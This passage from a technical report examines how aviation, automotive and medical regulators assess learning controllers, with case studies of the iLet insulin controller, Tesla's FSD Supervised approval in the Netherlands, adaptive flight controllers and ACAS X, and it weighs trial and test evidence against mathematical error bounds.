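The guidance has moved ahead of the proposed rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and "advanced automation", where the human may be at a remote site or absent. Advanced automation matters for control because a learned controller issues commands many times a second, too often for a human to approve each one.

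Issue 03 seems to take a modest position on proof. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA considers it impossible to verify every behavior of a learning system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. The claim of impossibility is too pessimistic if it refers to a small network's outputs, because the collision-avoidance networks show that a network can in some cases be verified over a whole region of inputs. The claim is more convincing for a complete system that includes cameras and weather.

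The blog also describes an independent oversight system that could take over supervision in operations without a human supervisor, much like the monitors of run-time assurance. It adds that if an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, its required assurance level could drop by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would depart from certification practice, which has traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents.

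The tightest restrictions concern criticality and when learning happens. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only offline supervised learning, and only in applications whose learned parts contain no items at levels A or B. Software that could crash an airliner by moving its control surfaces wrongly is normally at level A, so this excludes most learned flight control. The quoted restriction has no exception for a model with a proven error bound. Developers also cannot claim a lower level merely because the learned component is a small part of a larger system, so it matters how much credit they can get for an independent monitor.

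### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA started from applications instead of general guidance. Companies bring a concrete product, and the agency agrees with each on a means of compliance, which it records in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends beginning with low-criticality functions and using existing methods wherever they work. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which learns offline, from "learning" AI, which learns online, and the first approvals are for learned AI.

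In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence in each system. They concern the deployed model more than the process that produced it:

- its precision, meaning how closely its outputs agree with the expected ones in the modelling data
- its behavior inside and outside the intended operating domain
- the expected error of its predictions, as a statistical measurement
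- a quantitative level of confidence in its outputs
- the sensitivity of its outputs to changes in the inputs
- the completeness of the data over the whole range of valid inputs

The FAA asks for measurements of the model. A Gaussian process could supply several of these directly through its standard deviation, but neural-network verifiers and conformal prediction can supply some of them for other models. A safety proof needs a limit on how the true plant behaves between data points, which the FAA's list does not mention.

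The two authorities hope to agree on a common standard, which SAE in the United States is developing as ARP6983 and EUROCAE in Europe as ED-324. It extends the usual V-shaped development sequence, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. A second V covers data, training and verification of the trained model, and together they form a W. Existing standards such as DO-178C still apply once the model is implemented as software.

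The standard's publication has slipped. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the date, but ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from June by a group that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of the year. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on development processes and includes too little about evaluating the finished model. This criticism seems fair for controllers, because a company can document its data and training impeccably and still produce a policy that destabilises the plant.

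### Cars

Rules for cars cover how the vehicle behaves and how its maker is organised. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies to driver assistance that steers and controls speed continuously while the driver remains responsible. The system must monitor whether the driver is still engaged and warn them if not. An approval authority or its technical service audits the maker's safety documentation and tests the car on a track and on public roads. After approval, the maker must monitor the system in service and report safety-relevant events. These duties are the same whether the steering commands come from a neural network or a hand-written formula.

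Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 lets a national authority grant an exemption for new technology that conflicts with existing rules, subject to authorisation by the European Commission. The manufacturer must describe the conflict and present test results showing at least the level of safety and environmental protection that the existing rules would have achieved. While the Commission decides, the authority may issue a provisional approval valid only in its own country, though other member states may choose to accept it.

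Rules for automated driving can be mathematically precise without requiring a proof. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. If a slower vehicle cuts in, and its sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

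where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term corresponds to braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for the delay before braking takes full effect. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The maker doesn't have to prove that its controller succeeds in every such case. It presents its safety analysis and its own test results, and the examiners try a selection of scenarios.

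The UN's vehicle forum set June 2026 as its target for adopting rules on automated driving that go beyond lane keeping. The draft centers on a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. Examiners would audit the manufacturer's safety management and assess this argument, using track tests, road tests and reports from vehicles in service as further evidence. A theorem about a safety filter could support one claim in the argument, but the manufacturer would also need evidence that the theorem's assumptions hold on real roads.

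### Glucose controllers and planned changes

An automated glucose controller reads a patient's sensor, calculates an insulin dose and commands a pump. Interoperable controllers can work with pumps and sensors from different makers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them under 21 CFR 862.1356, which sets requirements specific to this type of device, called "special controls".

The maker must provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and the situations in which they will use the device. It must also study whether people can operate the device safely, and specify which pumps and sensors may connect to it. It must show by testing that therapy remains safe if the connection fails. The FDA can require further data collection after the device goes on sale, to confirm its safety in everyday use and detect rare harms. The rule does not require a Lyapunov function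 or a bound on the error of a glucose model.

Unlike such a bound, clinical data show how a population fared, including the effects of meals, exercise and forgotten doses that a model might omit. But a trial with a few hundred patients can miss a dangerous response that affects one in 10,000. A theorem could cover a patient who responds this way if its assumptions hold for that patient, which is again a medical question.

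Since December 2022, US law has also allowed a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes after approval without a new application for each. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

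For instance, the maker of a glucose controller could plan to retrain its prediction model every year on data from new patients. The protocol might allow a release only if the new version predicts low glucose at least as reliably as the old one on test data not used in training. The guidance also allows plans for automatic updates, so it comes closer to allowing online learning than the aviation authorities' initial policies do.

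The change plan sets a test that each new version must pass, so nobody has to prove in advance that every possible version is safe. The protection depends on how reliable the test is, and frequent updates weaken that protection. If the test accepts a harmful version 1 percent of the time, and the maker tries 50 harmful versions independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39 percent.

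### Do the rules favour any kind of model?

No rule described here prescribes Gaussian processes or forbids neural networks, but restrictions on how a system learns affect some methods more than others. A Gaussian process that learns the errors in a drone's model from recorded flights, and is then frozen, fits EASA's initial category of offline supervised learning. It falls outside that category if it keeps adding measurements in flight, even when its uniform error bound remains valid. Safe exploration, for which theorists developed many of these bounds, is therefore among the uses aviation authorities are least ready to approve.

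Strict standards can also favour analysable models indirectly. EASA notes in Issue 02 that aviation's safety requirements are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, although most of the applications it receives are still for learning systems. This supports the view that inspectable systems are easier to approve. But these applicants were moving towards explicitly stated knowledge, whereas a Gaussian process is still a data-driven model.

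Authorities accept proofs as evidence. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out how formal methods can replace some tests of ordinary software, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list the formal analysis of neural networks among the methods EASA is exploring. A proof can also reduce what an applicant has to show about its tools. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. By that principle, a company could use an unqualified neural network to search for a Lyapunov function, provided a trusted checker confirms the result.

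A company that relied on a Gaussian process bound would have to defend the bound's assumptions like any other claim in its safety assessment. EASA's suggested questions for applicants include whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift after deployment. Flight records can help answer both questions, but they cannot establish an upper limit on the RKHS norm. An examiner could ask where the company's value for that limit came from, and Fiedler and colleagues found no general way to answer.

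## Which learning controllers have been approved, and on what evidence?

Patients and drivers already use learning controllers approved by public authorities. In the United States, an insulin system adapts its doses to its wearer. In the Netherlands and about a dozen other European countries, a large learned model is allowed to steer a car while the driver supervises. Controllers that adapt in flight have a longer history, though mostly in research aircraft.

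### The iLet insulin controller

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so they have to take it to keep their blood glucose down. Too little insulin leaves glucose dangerously high, and too much can make them lose consciousness. The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and controls an insulin pump. The FDA cleared it on 19 May 2023 for people aged six and over.

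The iLet needs only the user's body weight to start, whereas other automated systems need settings from the user or a doctor, such as the background rate of insulin and the amount of carbohydrate that one unit covers. According to the clearance summary from the FDA (2023), three algorithms then run in parallel: one adapts the background (basal) dose, another adds corrections, and the third doses for meals. Users describe a meal as usual, more than usual or less than usual instead of counting carbohydrates. The algorithm learns over time how to respond to each user's needs, according to the FDA's press release. This online learning has no end date, and the term for it in the clearance summary is "lifelong adaptive learning".

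Beta Bionics had to show that the iLet was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, Tandem's Control-IQ. The public summary contains no stability proof and no error bound for a model of the patient. The main evidence is a 13-week randomised trial that compared the iLet with usual treatment plus a glucose sensor in 440 adults and children at 16 US clinics.

The trial results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The main measure, HbA1c, reflects average glucose over about three months. It fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent with the iLet and stayed at 7.7 percent with usual treatment. Severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose so low that the patient needs help, occurred 17.7 times per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual treatment. These rates come from only about a dozen events, so the difference could easily be chance, but the trial could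 not rule out a real increase.

Online learners generally violate the conditions for statistical testing, but the trial largely avoided this problem by treating each patient's 13 weeks as one test. Every iLet started with the same learning rule and then became a slightly different controller. The trial measured the outcome of this whole process, including any early mistakes, so it tested the learning rule rather than one particular controller. This works because learning starts afresh with each patient. If a fleet of robots pooled everything they learned, the whole fleet would provide only one such test.

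About 330 participants used the iLet. Even if none of them had experienced a particular harm, its true frequency could still be almost 1 percent over 13 weeks. The trial also shows little about what happens after years of adaptation. Two users developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by a lack of insulin. The FDA's summary attributes both cases to failures of the infusion set, which carries insulin from the pump into the body. A trial of the complete system could reveal such failures, which an error bound for a glucose model would not have covered.

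### What the dose limits can and cannot do

Whatever the iLet has learned, fixed limits restrict the doses it can command. The FDA compares them with those of Control-IQ.

| Limit | Control-IQ | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| Basal rate | 15 units an hour | 11.5 units an hour |
| Largest single dose | 25 units | 30 units, or 24 for an announced meal |
| Largest automatic correction | 6 units | 3 units, or 6 after a manual reading while the sensor is offline |

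These limits would stop a gross error, such as a command for 100 units, but they do not prove that a permitted dose is safe. If one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, three units lower it by 150, which suits a patient at 270 but could kill one at 150. The device can also act every five minutes, and the summary lists no limit on the hourly total, so the algorithms have to account for insulin that is still working. A proof would need a bound on how strongly the patient responds to insulin, which is much of what the device is designed to learn.

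The iLet's fallback also depends on learning. If the sensor stops sending data, the device sets basal doses from the patient's past needs and accepts finger-prick readings. In the Simplex architecture, by contrast, the baseline controller is independent of the learner. Some trial participants tested the fallback for 48 to 60 hours, and users are supposed to rely on it as briefly as possible.

Beta Bionics also submitted a hazard analysis, a cybersecurity analysis and a simulated-use study of whether people could operate the device correctly. In September 2023 the FDA extended the use of Fiasp, a faster insulin, from adults to children aged six and over. The clearance, which Innolitics reproduces, left the algorithm and dose limits unchanged, but a faster insulin changes the system being controlled. The company supported the extension with a 13-week study of 46 users aged 6 to 17, which had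 no control group.

### What learns in Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla sold its system as Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised until autumn 2026, when it adopted the name Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system steers, brakes and accelerates. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road.

The learned part of Tesla's system covers far more than the iLet's does. Kurek's abstract for a company talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes large models that control Tesla's wheeled and legged robots "end-to-end", from camera pixels to actuators. According to Tesla's *The Future of Transport*, the training material covers over 100 years of driving scenarios, collected from more than six million cars. Tesla previously used separate hand-engineered modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people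 think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modules were much easier to debug but that it was very hard to write human values into them as code.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) gives the approved software version as 2026.3.6. The approval thus applies to a particular version. Learning happens offline, though Tesla can train a new version and submit it for approval.

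Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, explain RDW's difficulty with such models. An end-to-end model may not meet every requirement of UN Regulation 171 because it "sometimes cannot practically be bound by specific limits". Traditional tests also assume that a car's behaviour is repeatable. If a car with a simple braking rule brakes for a dummy in one test, an examiner can expect it to do so again, but a learned model might respond differently if the light changes slightly.

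RDW therefore relied on the Article 39 exemption, which requires equivalent safety. Its process includes auditing the manufacturer's safety management, reviewing the safety concept, checking the simulation tools, and testing on tracks and public roads.

### What the Dutch tests can show

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment. The authority carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own, some in extreme weather, and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe. Tesla supplied these data, but RDW checked how the company had collected them and had its own experts review the statistical analysis, which compared the system with recent Tesla models that did not have it.

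That distance is too short to compare rates of serious crashes. Suppose the comparison cars have one serious crash per million kilometres. A system twice as dangerous would average 3.6 serious crashes over 1.8 million kilometres, but about 30 percent of the time it would have two or fewer, as an equally safe system typically would. RDW may have compared more frequent events, such as sudden braking or driver interventions, but it does not name its measures in the explanation.

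By mid-June, two months after approval, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". If this means that no such incident occurred, the true rate is probably below one per 8 million kilometres. But showing that the system causes no more deaths than American drivers do would take about 440 million kilometres without a fatality, or more than three years at the same pace. Tesla would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

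This distance tests the driver and the software together. That is appropriate for driver assistance, since the approval assumes an attentive driver, but it does not show how safe the model would be alone. The evidence also depends on how the driver behaves, and a test driver who knows examiners will study the drive may pay more attention than a commuter who has used the system every day for a year.

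RDW's public conclusion became more cautious, going from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June. Both times, RDW cited strict driver monitoring as the reason and did not compare the system with unassisted driving. The June wording is easier to defend and closer to what Article 39 requires.

### Disputed statistics and a closed file

Tesla also gave regulators statistics from the United States. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that the company compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a national rate that included much milder crashes. If airbags deploy in one crash out of five, this method would make a car of average safety look five times as safe as average. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety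 features. RDW told Reuters that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics, but did not say whether it had assessed these figures.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, questions RDW's statement that correct use contributes to road safety. In a letter for national ministers, ETSC writes that no public evidence supports the claim, and that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It also points to two US federal investigations, one into cars running red lights. RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable.

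Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because the evidence is not public. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for the European safety file to remain sealed. RDW says it is limited in what it can disclose because type approval involves commercially sensitive information. Outsiders therefore have to trust the authority that examined the test record, whereas they could check a published mathematical certificate themselves.

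### Limits on the car and the European vote

The driver remains responsible. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel, and the system warns an inattentive driver and eventually locks them out temporarily. For now, RDW also requires Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead of yearly. Gouweleeuw and Mostert add that each software update requires an assessment of its effect on the exemptions.

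Other governments pressed for tighter restrictions. The original version allowed drivers to set a speed up to 50 percent above the limit. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved a reduction to 10 percent in November. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts, drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres an hour, and warnings about inattention come earlier. An examiner can state and test each of these rules without understanding the learned model.

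The approval is still provisional. EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to extend it to the whole Union. Extension requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, previously one of the strongest critics, will vote in favour. Jakobi cites a letter in which the European Commission calls for further technical changes first. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

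ETSC objects to the procedure as well as the system. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it criticises the prospect of an unelected committee allowing hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads after a closed meeting.

### Controllers that adapt in flight

The third X-15, an American rocket plane, carried one of the earliest adaptive flight controllers, Honeywell's MH-96. The air's density changed enormously during a flight, and so did the effect of the control surfaces. The MH-96 compensated by keeping its feedback gain close to the point at which the loop would start to oscillate, so it needed little information about the aerodynamics. It worked well on many flights.

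On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance affected Michael Adams's X-15 in flight. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams brought it out of the spin, but the MH-96 controller did not reduce its gain in time, and the aircraft began to oscillate violently in pitch. It then broke up, killing Adams. The controller was not the only cause, since the aircraft had already gone out of control, but the oscillation prevented Adams from regaining control.

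Control surfaces can move only so fast, so when a controller commands faster movement, the correction arrives late. This delay is similar to the lag in the Rohrs counterexample. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky revisited the accident in 2010 and found in simulations that an adaptive controller derived from a Lyapunov function could have kept the aircraft stable. Their result supports the newer theory, though a simulation cannot reproduce everything that happened on the flight.

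In the 2000s, NASA tested neural networks that learned during flight on a modified F-15. The networks added corrections to a conventional controller, and engineers simulated damage by locking a tail surface in place. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it. Software limited the networks' commands, and the pilot could return to the conventional controller. The L1 flights on a Learjet and an F-16 also took place in research aircraft with a safety pilot.

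These tests show that adaptive controllers can fly aircraft, but permission for a research flight is far narrower than a certificate for an airliner. The permission covers particular aircraft, trained crews and planned manoeuvres, and the crew can stop the experiment.

Boeing engineers have reported moving an adaptive autopilot from flight tests into production for a laser-guided version of the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The adaptive part corrects a conventional autopilot when the bomb's aerodynamics differ from the model. A military customer decides whether to accept such a weapon, and it carries no passengers, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what a civil authority would require.

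### The ACAS X collision-avoidance tables

ACAS X is a family of collision-warning systems for aircraft. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, is a successor to TCAS. A computer determined which advice ACAS X should give and when by optimising on a model of how aircraft move, not by learning from flights. Descriptions of learned controllers sometimes include ACAS X because a programmer didn't work out this advice by hand.

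The designers assign a large cost to a near collision and small costs to alerts and changes of advice. For each situation s and possible advisory a, the computer calculates

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + the average over the next situation s' of the smallest Q(s', a').

It works backwards from the moment the aircraft are closest and stores the results in a table. Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. If the chance of a near collision is 0.2 percent without an alert and 0.05 percent with one, the expected penalty is 20 without an alert and 10 + 5 = 15 with one, so the system gives the alert. If the chance without an alert were only 0.1 percent, the expected penalty for staying silent would be 10, and the system would wait. The onboard computer looks up the current situation in the table, and the pilot normally follows the advice.

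Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published the specification for ACAS Xa in 2018, and the FAA accepts it as a basis for approving equipment. The evidence included flight tests and very large numbers of simulated encounters, many based on radar recordings of real traffic. The ACAS Xa table does not change in service.

A fixed table is much easier to examine than a learner that keeps changing. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues proved under which conditions certain advisories are safe, then checked a development version of the ACAS X table against those conditions. In some situations, the table's advice conflicted with their safety theorem. Some of these conflicts may have been deliberate compromises, since the table is also designed to avoid unnecessary alerts. An optimal table minimises the average penalty in its model, which doesn't guarantee that it prevents every collision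 a pilot could have avoided. The ACAS Xu research networks, the test case for neural-network verifiers, imitate tables from the same family.

### Gaussian processes in medicine and accelerators

Gaussian processes have guided experiments on living subjects and on expensive machines. In deep brain stimulation, an electrode sends pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and clinicians may spend months finding good settings. Cole and colleagues adapted the idea behind SafeOpt to this problem and tested it on rats. Their algorithm searched for the strongest stimulation that did not impair a rat's performance on a memory task, learning each rat's limit during the search. Other researchers have tested a safety-constrained Gaussian process search in patients with tremor.

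At the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, Kirschner and colleagues used related methods to tune particle accelerators. The algorithm adjusted magnets and other settings to improve the beam and to keep quantities such as beam losses below a limit. Excessive losses can damage equipment or make it radioactive, but an accelerator also has interlocks that switch off the beam. If the Gaussian process underestimates the uncertainty, it therefore usually causes an interruption rather than an accident.

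In both fields, researchers use the Gaussian process to choose the settings for the next trial, not to control the plant from moment to moment. They run the trials under supervision and with permission from an ethics committee or the laboratory that operates the machine, but this permission is not product approval.

No regulator is publicly known to have approved a controller whose safety case relies on a Gaussian process error bound. Such an approval could exist, since companies and authorities keep many safety files confidential, but none of the approvals described here depended on a bound of this kind.

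### The cases compared

| System | What learns or adapts | When | Who gave permission | Main evidence | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLet | Insulin doses for one patient | Online | FDA | Randomised trial with 440 participants | Dose limits |
| FSD Supervised | Large model from cameras to controls | Offline | RDW, for the Netherlands | Track and road tests, data from 1.8 million km | Attentive driver, speed limits, monthly reports |
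| X-15 with MH-96 | Feedback gain | Online | Research programme | Simulation and earlier flights | Test pilot |
| NASA's F-15 | Neural-network corrections | Online | NASA | Simulation and staged flight tests | Command limits, conventional controller |
| L1 on Learjet and F-16 | Estimate of unknown forces | Online | Research programmes | Theory, simulation and flight tests | Safety pilot |
| Laser-guided JDAM | Corrections to an autopilot | Online | Military customer | Flight tests | Conventional autopilot underneath |
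| ACAS Xa | Nothing in service; table optimised on a model | Offline | FAA, for equipment | Simulated encounters and flight tests | Pilot carries out the advice |
| Gaussian process tuning | Model of how settings affect results | Between trials | Ethics committees or laboratories | Simulation and supervised trials | Clinicians, machine interlocks |

The iLet and Tesla's driving model, the two learning controllers approved for public use, have little in common technically. The iLet keeps learning but adjusts only the doses of one drug for one person, within fixed limits. Tesla's model controls a car in traffic, but the approved version no longer learns and a driver must supervise it. In both cases the authority judged the complete system by its results and restricted how people may use it. Neither public record contains a proven bound on the error of what the controller learned.

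Theory played a larger part in the design of some research systems, especially L1 control. Engineers still flew L1 controllers with a safety pilot, who could protect the aircraft if one of the theorem's assumptions was false.

No company is publicly known to have offered a Gaussian process bound as its main evidence, so we cannot infer from the table that regulators would reject one. One reason may be the kinds of product that companies have chosen to build. A driving model that works from camera images is far beyond what a standard Gaussian process can handle. An insulin controller with a few inputs is a more plausible candidate, but its maker would still need clinical data to justify the bound's assumptions about patients.
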